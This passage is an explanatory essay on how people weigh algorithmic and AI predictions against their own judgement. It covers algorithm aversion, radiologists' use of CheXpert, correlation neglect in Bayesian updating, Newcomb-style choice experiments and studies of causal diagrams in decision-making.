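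People's choices also depend on whose judgement the algorithm would replace. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people, who chose a source for their paid estimate before seeing any evidence of its accuracy. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Participants were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but they had more confidence in themselves than in a stranger. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own judgement. This can't be the whole explanation, because seeing the model's mistakes also made people less willing to use it when the alternative was a stranger's estimate.

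The two teams also measured different things. The admissions officers had to let the model make all ten predictions or none, whereas people who guessed a man's weight could move part of the way towards the advice. Someone who would move 45% of the way towards a model's prediction might still refuse to let it replace their own.

People's preferences also depend on what they know about an algorithm's record. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed experiments whose authors had concluded that patients always prefer a human to a medical AI. They found that this was true only when the two had performed equally well, and that participants clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had performed better. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings were about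 equally divided. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many did not.

People may follow an AI after reading that it predicts better than humans, but lose confidence in it when they see it fail. Suppose a doctor reads that her hospital's software predicts deaths better than her colleagues do, and she starts to follow it. Then a patient dies after the software put his risk of death at 5%. She might see this as a clear mistake and lose confidence in the software, although a single death is only weak evidence against it.

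### Does the lack of an explanation put people off?

People who had seen the admissions model's predictions chose it less often than people who had not, but the model was equally opaque to both groups, so opacity alone cannot explain the difference. Opacity might make people react more strongly to mistakes, because someone who knows why a model went wrong can judge whether it will do so again. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest that people might feel more comfortable with a transparent model, or might avoid it because its weaknesses would be obvious.

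*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives more direct evidence that understanding matters. The researchers compared people with a recommender system, software that predicts what someone will like, at predicting which jokes a person would find funny. The experiment used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, according to *It's No Joke*, a blog post about the research. The software predicted better than strangers, friends and relatives did, but people were still reluctant to rely on it, partly because they thought the way a human picks a joke was easier to understand.

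Logg and colleagues think it can be reasonable to prefer a close friend's advice to an opaque algorithm's in matters of taste. Their view is less convincing when the algorithm predicts someone's taste better than the friend does, though people who don't know that may still have good reason to ask the friend.

*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) argues that people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way either a judge or an algorithm assesses whether a defendant will reoffend. The average was 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Among another 200 people, who had to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding, most of this gap disappeared, with averages of 3.22 for the judge and 3.03 for the algorithm.

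Bonezzi and colleagues found the same pattern for recruiters assessing video interviews and radiologists reading scans. They think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume another human does it similarly. In one test, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict reoffending and told others that people find it very hard. Having to explain the process then lowered participants' ratings of how well they understood the judge by 1.38 points in the first group and 0.48 in the second. The drops for the algorithm did not differ significantly between the groups. In another test, participants who first described how they differed from a radiologist overestimated their understanding of radiologists much less.

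People's sense that they understand human decision-makers better than algorithms may not be entirely an illusion. After explaining the decision process, participants still rated their understanding of the recruiter at 3.74 and of the algorithm at 2.94. The main experiments measured how well people felt they understood a decision, not whether they followed it, but an additional experiment found that this illusory understanding increased trust in human decisions. If Bonezzi and colleagues are right, people who reject an algorithm because it is opaque may be turning to a human whose reasoning is just as opaque to them.

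### Letting people contribute to the prediction

People may also resist an algorithm because it leaves them no part in the decision. *Future of Work* reports that Kawaguchi tested a remedy at a company that runs drinks vending machines. His algorithm advised workers on which products to stock to increase revenue. They were generally reluctant to follow its advice, but became more willing once it took their own sales forecasts into account.

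There are at least two possible reasons. The workers may have had information that the algorithm lacked, such as that a nearby office was about to close, so their forecasts could have improved the advice. Or they may have been more willing to accept a recommendation they had helped to produce. Neither reason requires them to understand the algorithm any better, and a worker whose forecast is one of many inputs may still have no idea why the algorithm recommends replacing the iced coffee.

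A laboratory study fits the second reason. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. People were more willing to use the imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even if only slightly. Their changes could make a forecast less accurate, but it may still be more accurate than the forecast of someone who refuses to use the algorithm.

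A company benefits from an algorithm's advice only where its workers follow it. Suppose the advice would raise revenue by 10% at each of ten equally busy vending machines, but workers follow it at only four. Total revenue then rises by 4%. In Kawaguchi's experiment, workers tended to follow the advice at machines whose sales varied a lot and tended not to follow it at the busiest ones, where there may have been more money to gain.

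### Predictions about one's own choice

Dietvorst and colleagues used a statistical model, and Logg and colleagues used averages of people's answers, so their results do not show whether people lose confidence in a language model after seeing it make mistakes. People could react quite differently to a language model's mistakes, because it can offer reasons when asked and because they may use it for many tasks at which it is not equally good.

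*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports a different kind of influence. Many participants changed their decision because they believed that an AI had made a prediction about them, even though they had to choose without seeing it. Part of the experiment used a language model.

A participant sees two boxes. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. The participant can take both boxes or only Box B. Before the choice, the participant reads that an AI has already predicted it. If the AI predicted "only B", Box B contains $3, and if it predicted "both", Box B is empty. Nothing the participant does now can change the contents, so there are four possible payments:

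| Choice | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more in either column, which is the causal argument for taking both. The evidential argument for taking only Box B applies if a participant believes that the AI has a probability p of having correctly predicted whichever choice she makes. She then expects 3p dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars from both boxes, so she expects more from Box B alone when p is above 2/3. With p at 0.9, for example, she expects $2.70 from Box B alone and $1.30 from both boxes.

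The evidential argument uses P(B is full | she takes only B), while the causal argument uses P(B is full | do(she takes only B)). The second probability is the same whatever she does, because someone filled or emptied the box earlier. The puzzle is a version of Newcomb's paradox, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about it.

In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had determined the contents. In the second study, which had 601 participants, 42% to 45% took only Box B with an AI and 15% with a random generator. Some participants had first exchanged eight messages about their attitudes to risk and luck with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, a 2025 language model, but this made no detectable difference.

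No AI in these experiments predicted anyone's choice. In the first study, the program always put $3 in Box B, so everyone who took only that box gave up a dollar. Naito and Shirado calculate that this behaviour reduced average earnings by at least 10.7% (if Box B was always full) and at most 42.9% (if it was always empty).

They conclude that the supposed prediction moved people towards evidential reasoning. This fits many of the participants' comments, but probably not every choice. On average, participants in the second study thought the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62% or 63% of the time, slightly below the two-thirds needed to make Box B alone the better bet. Those who took only Box B did not have significantly more faith in the AI than those who took both, though they were more willing to take risks. One participant took only Box B to outwit the AI, expecting it to predict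 that they would take both, but that prediction would have left Box B empty.

A human predictor can have the same effect. In a third study, 303 people read stories with a similar structure. In one, a company decides whether to offer someone a job by predicting whether that person will attend an interview elsewhere. Across the stories, participants gave up the extra option 10.6% of the time when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI made one and 36.6% when a human expert did.

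In the last study, 201 people made the choice with the boxes five times and saw the result after each round. When the AI always predicted "both", people who took only Box B got nothing. The share taking only Box B fell to 30.6% by the fifth round, so the AI's prediction became more accurate even though it never changed. When the AI always predicted "only B", the share did not fall. People in that group who took only Box B saw a correct prediction and received $3 each time, so they had little reason to notice that taking both boxes would have paid $4.

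## How do people combine a machine's prediction with their own judgement?

Someone who partly relies on a prediction has to combine it with what she already believes. Probability theory gives an exact method for doing this, so researchers can compare what people do with what they should have done.

### Multiplying the evidence

The method is easiest to follow in odds. A 10% chance of pneumonia is the same as odds of 1 to 9, because one patient has it for every nine who do not. The strength of a piece of evidence, which statisticians call its likelihood ratio, is how many times as often it turns up in patients with the disease as in patients without it. Multiplying the odds by the strength of each independent piece of evidence gives the updated odds.

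Suppose one in ten of the patients who come for a chest X-ray has pneumonia. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 15% of the others, so seeing one has a strength of 4. An AI flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others, so a flag has a strength of 6. If a patient has both a shadow and a flag, and the two are independent, the odds of pneumonia are

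(1 / 9) × 4 × 6 = 24 / 9

This is a probability of 24/33, or about 73%. If the hospital treats everyone whose probability is above 50%, it should treat this patient.

The shadow alone would have given odds of 4 to 9, or 31%, and the flag alone 6 to 9, or 40%. The correct answer, 73%, is higher than both, so no average of the two could reach it. Averaging suits guesses about the distance between two cities, because both guesses are estimates of the same number with different errors. In the pneumonia case, both figures start from the same 10%, and each adds evidence that the other lacks. A researcher measuring weight on advice would see the radiologist go from 31% past the AI's 40% to 73% and record an overshoot, even though her answer was correct.

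*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with a very rare disease. The AI uses laboratory tests and data from past patients, while the doctor uses what she observes at the bedside. Neither set of evidence may be strong enough alone to justify treatment, but the two together may be, so the AI's advice can be worth much more to the doctor than to someone with no information of her own.

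### Counting the same shadow twice

Multiplying 4 by 6 is correct only if, among patients with pneumonia and separately among those without it, the AI flags patients no more often when the radiologist sees a shadow than when the radiologist doesn't. This is unlikely when the AI and the radiologist use the same image. An old scar that looks like pneumonia to a radiologist may well lead the AI to flag the patient too.

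The table shows 2,000 invented patients, of whom 200 have pneumonia. The radiologist and the AI are exactly as accurate as before.

| | 200 patients with pneumonia | 1,800 patients without |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist sees a shadow | 120 | 270 |
| AI flags the X-ray | 120 | 180 |
| Both, if they are independent | 72 | 27 |
| Both, if they often respond to the same shadow | 105 | 135 |

If the radiologist's reading and the AI's flag are independent, 72 of the 99 patients with both a shadow and a flag have pneumonia, the same 73% as before. If the radiologist and the AI often respond to the same shadow, only 105 of 240 such patients have it, or about 44%. In that case, among patients in whom the radiologist sees a shadow, the AI flags 87.5% of those with pneumonia and half of those who are healthy. Once she has seen the shadow, the flag therefore has a strength of only 1.75, and the two together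 have a strength of 7 instead of 24. A radiologist who still multiplies 4 by 6 will put the chance of pneumonia at 73% and treat the patient, although the correct figure of 44% is below the hospital's 50% threshold for treatment.

The first two rows are the same in either case, so even if the radiologist knew exactly how accurate she and the AI each are, she couldn't tell whether the answer is 73% or 44%. She could find out by seeing which features of this image the AI's prediction was based on, or from records of how often patients had pneumonia when she suspected it and the AI predicted it. But an opaque prediction doesn't show her those features, and few doctors keep such records. Knowing what information the software receives helps a little. If it receives only the X-ray, she can treat a blood test as largely separate evidence, but she still can't tell whether the prediction was based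 on the shadow she noticed or on something she missed.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people made it when combining information from several sources.

### An experiment with radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how professionals combine an AI's predictions with their own. They asked 227 radiologists to examine chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings: an opacity in the lungs and an abnormality in the middle of the chest, where the heart is.

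The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition but no reasons. Before starting, the radiologists read how it was built and how it compared with radiologists in earlier research, and looked at 50 X-rays alongside its predictions. They knew it used only the image.

In the experiment, radiologists saw X-rays with or without the AI's prediction, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Every radiologist worked under all four conditions. Most saw each patient only once, but 33 in Vietnam diagnosed the same 60 patients under every condition, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Another 35 diagnosed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. With these two groups, Agarwal and colleagues could see how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion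 of a particular patient.

The experiment measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital, because most chest conditions have no definitive test. These radiologists saw both the images and the patients' histories, and a finding counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case with the finding than to one without it 85% of the time. A formula that combined a radiologist's probability with the AI's raised this to 88%, so using both could be more accurate than using the AI alone.

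Seeing the AI's prediction brought the radiologists' probabilities 18.3% closer to it, but on average no closer to the panel's verdict. It also made them about 4% slower. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4.0%. The radiologists therefore had useful contextual information, and they could learn from additional facts when these came as notes and test results.

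The AI's average effect combines gains and losses. Its predictions helped radiologists when they put the probability of a finding close to zero, and did harm when the probability was in the uncertain middle range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed the judgements of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Someone who combines information correctly can't expect to do worse with more of it, because she can ignore the addition. The radiologists must therefore have used the predictions incorrectly in some way.

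### Underweighting and ignoring overlap

Agarwal and colleagues describe the possible mistakes with a formula, which in odds is

final odds = (own odds)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

The radiologist's own odds are those she would give without the AI. She combines the evidence correctly if b and d are both 1 and she uses the strength that the AI's evidence has after allowing for what she has already seen. In the pneumonia example with overlap, that strength is 1.75. A b of 0.5 would make evidence with a strength of 4 count as if it had a strength of 2. If b is less than d, she gives the AI too little weight compared with her own judgement, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. If b is greater, she gives it too much, which they call automation bias.

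A radiologist who only underweights the AI can't be worse off for seeing it. Suppose her odds are 4 to 9 and the AI's evidence should take them to 7 to 9. If she underweights that evidence, her new odds will fall between the two. Whenever they pass the threshold for treatment, giving the evidence its full weight would have taken her past it too. She may therefore fail to change some decisions that she should change, but she won't change any that she shouldn't.

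Ignoring the overlap, by contrast, may lead her to give the flag too much weight. She may count it as 6 when it adds only 1.75, and end up with odds of 24 to 9. Underweighting can partly make up for this. With a b of 0.26, evidence with a strength of 6 counts as about 1.6, which happens to be close to the correct 1.75.

But ignoring the overlap can also move her estimate in the wrong direction, and then underweighting only makes the mistake smaller. Suppose she sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 25%, and the AI's figure is 30%. Since only 10% of patients have pneumonia, a figure of 30% on its own is evidence for it, with a strength of almost 4. If she treats this as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate, to about 32% if b is 0.26 and d is 1. But suppose that for shadows like this one, the AI usually gives about 70% when the patient has pneumonia and about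 30% when the cause is an old scar. Its 30% is then evidence of a scar, and she should lower her estimate below 25%. An observer would see her move towards a more accurate adviser and think it sensible.

The radiologists seem to have both underweighted the AI's prediction and ignored its overlap with their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. They compared three versions of the formula, and the one in which radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading fitted much better than the two that allowed for overlap. When the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their probabilities when combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them, an error that underweighting alone can't produce.

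The researchers then grouped the radiologists' assessments by the expected effect of ignoring the overlap. In 25% of them, the AI should still have been able to help, and the average distance from the panel's verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.095. In 23%, ignoring the overlap should have made the assessments worse, and the distance rose by 0.042. In the remaining 52%, the theory makes no clear prediction, and the distance rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these changes almost cancel out, which fits the lack of any average gain.

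The formula predicted the directions better than the sizes. It implied an improvement of 0.018, but the actual improvement was 0.095, so radiologists probably did something else that it does not capture. Agarwal and colleagues also did not register this part of the analysis in advance. They prove that overweighting an AI can make people worse off too, so a harmful effect alone does not show that people ignored the overlap. However, the low estimate of b makes overweighting an unlikely explanation for the average result here. Their proof that underweighting is harmless also requires d to be exactly 1, and 0.88 is only close to that.

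People do not always give a machine so little weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which 69 participants gave an estimated weight of 0.65 to advice from an "enterprise AI" and 0.55 to advice from either a "personal AI" or a human expert. These weights are the share of the distance to the advice that participants moved, so they aren't directly comparable with b. They also depend on the method of calculation, since averaging individual participants' weights instead of pooling all the rounds gave 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert.

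Giving the machine's prediction the same weight every time would be wrong in many cases, even if that weight were right on average, because the person sometimes knows more than the machine and sometimes less. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes a study by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less so.

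### Judging one's own accuracy and the machine's

To decide how much weight to give a machine's prediction in each case, a person needs some idea of when she is likely to be right and when the machine is. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, found little sign that people can tell. They recruited Americans online and gave each of them 40 short profiles. In one task, 1,156 people predicted whether defendants released before trial would miss their court date or be arrested again. In the other, 732 people predicted whether borrowers would default. In each task, one group made predictions unaided, while five groups saw a statistical risk tool's estimate, each in a different format.

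Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and a prediction of 50% scores 0.75.

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the tool's figure | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who made a prediction first, then saw the figure | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The tool helped people, but they would have done even better by copying it. They had little to add, because the profiles contained the same facts the tool used, plus the defendants' race and sex. Adjusting a machine's figure makes least sense when people have almost no information that the machine lacks. Some participants said they mostly followed the tool. Others started from its figure and adjusted it, consulted it only when unsure, or ignored it.

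Participants who were more confident in their decisions did not do better in any of the groups that saw the tool, and did worse in two of the borrower groups. Participants also rated the tool's accuracy, which varied somewhat because each of them saw a different 40 cases. No group rated the tool higher when it had performed better, and three of the ten groups rated it lower. Only one group relied more on the tool's better predictions than on its worse ones.

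This test was hard because everyone used the same tool and most groups never learned how the cases turned out, so they could hardly have known whether the tool was more or less accurate than usual on their cases. But one group in each task saw the outcome after every prediction, and it was no better at judging its own accuracy or the tool's. The participants were not judges or loan officers, so the results do not show how well professionals would do.

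The weight people gave the tool also depended on the defendant's race, although the tool did not use race. When the tool's figure was higher than what people without it predicted, participants who saw the figure before making their own prediction gave it an average weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. The difference was only 0.07 among participants who had to make their own prediction first.

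Professionals can come to reject fewer of a machine's findings over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The AI gave a yes-or-no result, and when it detected a clot it highlighted the suspicious region. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off.

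The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have come to defer to the AI, and we can't tell which from how often they agreed with it. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the AI arrived, even though each radiologist was reading more scans. That is reassuring, but hospitals could miss fewer clots, or a few more, without a visible change in the overall death rate. A yes-or-no flag also doesn't show whether the AI was nearly certain or barely over its threshold. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, whether the AI's prediction helped or did harm depended on how certain it was.

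### Dividing the cases

If people can't combine two judgements well, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate who should decide it: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. They assumed that the AI was free and that a radiologist's time was worth $10 per patient. They estimated from the radiologists' choices that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

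For opacities in the lungs, the best arrangement left almost every case to the AI if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. When a missed diagnosis was costly enough, the best arrangement used a radiologist in 51% of cases, usually without the AI. When the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, it made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone still did better. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best arrangement would have had them work with the AI far more often. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, not to both.

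Amin and colleagues reach a more general version of this conclusion using a mathematical model in which people completely ignore the overlap between the machine's information and their own. When the overlap is low, the machine's advice helps people despite this mistake. When it is moderate, advice does harm if the machine is weak but helps if the machine is better. When it is high, advice is never the best option, and the person should decide alone until the machine is good enough to take over the decision entirely. At any level of overlap, the machine should eventually decide alone if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using its advice.

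The radiologist could also enter her own probability before seeing the AI's, and a formula could combine the two, as in the calculation that reached 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this in practice, and they point out that people might report different probabilities if they knew how the formula would use them.

The case for dividing the work between radiologists and the AI depends partly on using the expert panel as the standard for accuracy. When Agarwal and colleagues instead judged each radiologist against the other participants' average opinion, the AI was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. That standard may overstate the radiologists' accuracy, because it counts any mistake they shared as correct. The main findings about when the AI helped and when it did harm held up under several alternative standards. Agarwal and colleagues first issued their results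 in 2023, but they used a 2019 model that took only the image as input. If an AI also used the clinical history, radiologists would have less information that the AI lacked, and the best division of cases could change. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to generative AI.

"Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," one of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, has since said in the Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). He and the cardiologist Eric Topol suggest three ways of separating the work. The AI could prepare the case, for instance by gathering the relevant history from the patient's records, and leave the interpretation to the radiologist. The radiologist could make the diagnosis and leave the AI to draft the report and suggest follow-up. Or the hospital could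 sort the cases, giving some to the AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to both. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that he finds sorting the cases the most promising.

He and Topol present this as a framework for hospitals to test in pilot programmes. A hospital could switch between the arrangements, for example by letting the AI go first at night and the radiologist go first when teaching. Under some arrangements, the radiologist still has to combine judgements. If she reads the AI's summary of a patient's records, she has to decide how far to rely on it. As Agarwal and colleagues explain, an opacity on an X-ray is more likely to be cancer if the patient has no cough, so a summary that left out a cough could mislead her.

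Sorting the cases removes the problem wherever the AI or the radiologist decides alone, but it has two drawbacks. If the AI clears an X-ray by itself, nobody reads the patient's history, which was the only thing in the experiment that made radiologists more accurate on average. And if the hospital gives the AI the cases in which it is most confident, these will include its confident mistakes.

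## Do people's own causal models improve their decisions?

People can use a fact that a machine lacks, such as something in a patient's clinical history, only if they have some idea of how it bears on the outcome. When people set a prediction aside, it is often because of such an idea, and whether they should depends on how good the idea is.

### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians with formulas in 1954, also described the best case for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. She should ignore the formula's prediction, even if its record is much better than hers.

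Her override is sound because she is sure of the fact, the formula does not take it into account, and a man who has just broken his leg is very unlikely to go out. The strength of the effect matters most. The odds that he will go start at 9 to 1, so a new fact makes him more likely to stay home than to go only if it is more than nine times as common among men who stay in as among men who go. A broken leg easily meets this standard, but looking tired does not. If men who stay in are twice as likely to look tired as men who go, the odds fall only to 9 to 2, which is still an 82% chance that he will go.

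Suppose the formula gives each of 100 men a 90% chance of going, and 90 of them go. Of the ten who stay at home, one has a broken leg and four others looked tired that afternoon. Eighteen of the 90 who go also looked tired. The formula is right about 90 men, and an observer who overrides it only for the broken leg is right about 91. If she also overrides it for the tired men, she corrects five mistakes in total but makes 18 new ones, so she is right about only 77.

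Meehl and others later argued that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many of them. One likely reason is that tiredness explains why a man might stay at home as well as a broken leg does, and neither explanation includes a probability. People also often never find out whether they were right to override a prediction. A parole board that keeps a man in prison because he seemed evasive will not learn whether he would have reoffended.

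### Adding a diagram to what people already believe

If people make bad decisions because their causal models are incomplete, better models should help. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How causal information affects decisions* with American adults on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read about an imaginary person and chose the best advice from a few options. Some saw only the question, while others also saw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, or a text with the same content. Nobody saw a prediction, so the experiments show how people combine causal information with their own beliefs, but not whether they should overrule a machine.

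The first experiment, with 1,718 participants, was about Jane, a new student who wants to avoid gaining weight. She could take a half-hour walk every weekend, maintain a healthy diet, avoid going out with friends or watch less television. The researchers counted the healthy diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of a change in weight. Participants chose it less often when they had either the diagram or the text.

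In the second experiment, 582 participants answered a question about Bob, who has type 2 diabetes and usually meets his friends at a burger restaurant. The best advice was to order a chicken salad and ask his friends to go for a bike ride, because this addressed two causes of high blood sugar. Here the diagram helped people who did not have diabetes. The third experiment repeated both questions with new participants, and the fourth added one about a man who wants to make his savings safer before he retires and another about preventing diabetes.

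| Question | Correct without causal information | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 88.8% | 80.1% (diagram) |
| Weight, repeated | 89.1% | 77.4% (diagram) |
| Managing diabetes, people without it | 69.9% | 86.6% (diagram) |
| Managing diabetes, repeated | 66.9% | 86.6% (diagram) |
| Retirement savings | 70.3% | 58.0% (diagram or text) |
| Preventing diabetes, people without it | 68.9% | 66.1% (diagram or text) |

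Confidence followed the same pattern in the third experiment. The share of participants who were very confident in their answer fell from 82.6% to 69.5% when they saw the diagram about weight. Among people without diabetes, it rose from 41.7% to 68.8% when they saw the diagram about Bob.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that causal information helps in unfamiliar domains and can do harm in familiar ones, because people find it hard to combine with what they already believe. Participants could read the diagrams, since they answered about 80% of questions correctly when the topic was a conveyor belt, robots that respond to coloured light or aliens that transmit thoughts. People with experience of a topic spent as long on the page as people without it, so they probably did not ignore the diagram.

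There is much less evidence about the role of personal experience. Only 23 people in the second experiment had type 2 diabetes. Eight of the 13 who saw no diagram chose the right answer, as did five of the ten who saw one. The difference between the diagram's effect on them and its effect on other people was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). In the fourth experiment, causal information lowered the accuracy of people with diabetes from 100% to 41.7%, but there were only 19 of them. Causal information also made people less accurate on the retirement question, whether or not they had made choices about a retirement plan before.

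Almost nine in ten participants gave Jane the right advice using only what they already knew, so these results don't mean that people's own causal models are bad. The diagram gave them other causes to think about, and some then chose a worse option.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think that they understand how things work much better than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday objects such as a tap, then to explain in detail how the objects worked and rate their understanding again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. Bonezzi and colleagues used a version of this method to show that people overestimate how well they understand the way judges and radiologists make decisions.

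The illusion could explain why people make poor use of causal information. Someone who thinks she already knows what causes diabetes has little reason to study a diagram of it, and may not notice where it differs from her own beliefs. Kleinberg and Marsh, in *Tell me something I don’t know* (2020), tested whether people would use a diagram better after discovering gaps in their knowledge. Both had worked on the earlier experiments. (This is Samantha Kleinberg, not the Kleinberg who wrote about umbrellas and rain dances.)

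One study recruited 171 people without diabetes and 103 with type 2. Half had to explain, step by step, how people develop diabetes and how lifestyle and treatment control it. Their average rating of their own understanding fell from 4.63 to 4.24 out of 7. The other half only listed facts about diabetes, and their ratings hardly changed. Everyone then answered five questions about preventing or managing the disease, with or without a diagram.

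Among people without diabetes who had only listed facts, those with the diagram answered 60.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 74.8% for those without it. Among people without diabetes who had tried to explain the disease, the scores were 70.6% with the diagram and 71.2% without it. Trying to explain diabetes removed the harm, but the diagram still did not help. The diagram had no detectable effect on people with diabetes, who may have held their beliefs more firmly.

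In a second experiment, some participants without diabetes first took a quiz of 24 true-or-false questions about the disease. Among participants who did not take the quiz, accuracy was 58.6% with the diagram and 72.1% without it. Among those who did, accuracy was 71.8% with the diagram and 72.7% without it. Telling people their scores made no difference, and people with higher scores did not make better decisions.

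Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that people who notice a gap in their knowledge may use the diagram to fill it. They also note that participants may instead have become more willing to answer from their own knowledge and ignore the diagram, which would explain equally well why accuracy was the same with and without it.

The result also conflicts with the idea that causal information helps whenever people lack experience. None of the people who did worse with the diagram here had diabetes, and in the earlier experiments a diagram had helped similar people advise Bob. One difference is that the diagram about Bob was simple and came with a single question. The later diagrams had up to six factors and were each used for two or three questions, so participants had to work out which part mattered for each question.

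### Showing people only the causes that matter

Kleinberg and Marsh, in *It's Complicated* (2021), tested this possibility with 263 people who answered questions about body weight. One group saw a large diagram adapted from a British government map of the causes of obesity. Another saw a small diagram for each question, showing only the causes relevant to the right answer, and a third saw no diagram. Accuracy was 84.1% with the small diagrams, 68.1% with the large one and 68.3% with none.

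In a second experiment, some participants saw the large diagram with the relevant causes in orange. They got 75.7% right, compared with 61.5% for those who saw it without the colour and 65.4% for those who saw no diagram. The improvement over no diagram was not quite statistically significant.

The researchers also used the small and large structures for questions about aliens who make each other dance faster or slower. No one had beliefs about this beforehand, but participants still did much better with the small diagrams (81.4%) than with the large one (62.6%). Conflict with earlier beliefs is therefore only part of the problem, because people also have trouble finding the relevant causes among the irrelevant ones.

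However, someone can draw a small diagram only if they already know which causes matter for the decision. The small diagrams contained only the path to the right answer, so participants could do well by choosing the option that matched the picture. Choosing this way can lead people to a worse answer. One further question described Daniel, who is overweight and likes to watch television and cook at weekends. With no diagram, 96.4% of participants advised him to add vegetables to his recipes, and only one person advised him to fast-forward through the advertisements. Among participants who saw a small diagram with food advertisements as a cause of diet, and diet as a cause of weight, only 44.3% recommended the vegetables and 54.5% recommended skipping the advertisements.

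The diagram was correct, but acting on a remote cause is often less effective than acting on a direct one. If skipping advertisements improved Daniel's diet half the time, and a better diet reduced his weight half the time, skipping advertisements would reduce his weight only a quarter of the time. Participants gave the more direct advice when they relied on their own knowledge.

The same two researchers later studied more topics, including buying a house. *Causal information changes how we reason* (Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues, 2025) reports that narrowly targeted information again improved decisions, while additional information made them worse.

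In their own study, 337 people answered questions about weight, retirement and diabetes and explained each answer. Accuracy was 61.6% with no causal information, 53.5% when the information was given as text and 50.1% when it was given as a diagram. In their explanations, people combined the information with many other considerations, including how hard each option would be. One participant rejected a healthy diet because it was the hardest thing to do, while another chose it because it was one of the easier options.

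Without causal information, people who gave their prior knowledge or experience, or how practical an option was, as a reason were more likely to be right. With a diagram, these reasons no longer predicted accuracy. People who said afterwards that a text partly matched their beliefs did worse, while people who said it did not match did better. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues suggest that reconciling two overlapping accounts is harder than following one of them. This is plausible, but the study was exploratory. The researchers developed the categories from the same answers they then analysed, and did not measure whether participants' beliefs were true.

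The scoring may also exaggerate people's mistakes. In one question, Robert wants to reduce his risk of diabetes, and the correct answer is to take blood pressure medication. A participant who believed that high blood pressure is a sign of the risk, but that treating it would not prevent diabetes, would have chosen something else. That participant might be wrong about the medicine, but would still be distinguishing between predicting an outcome and changing it, as a good causal model requires.

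### Overruling a simple rule

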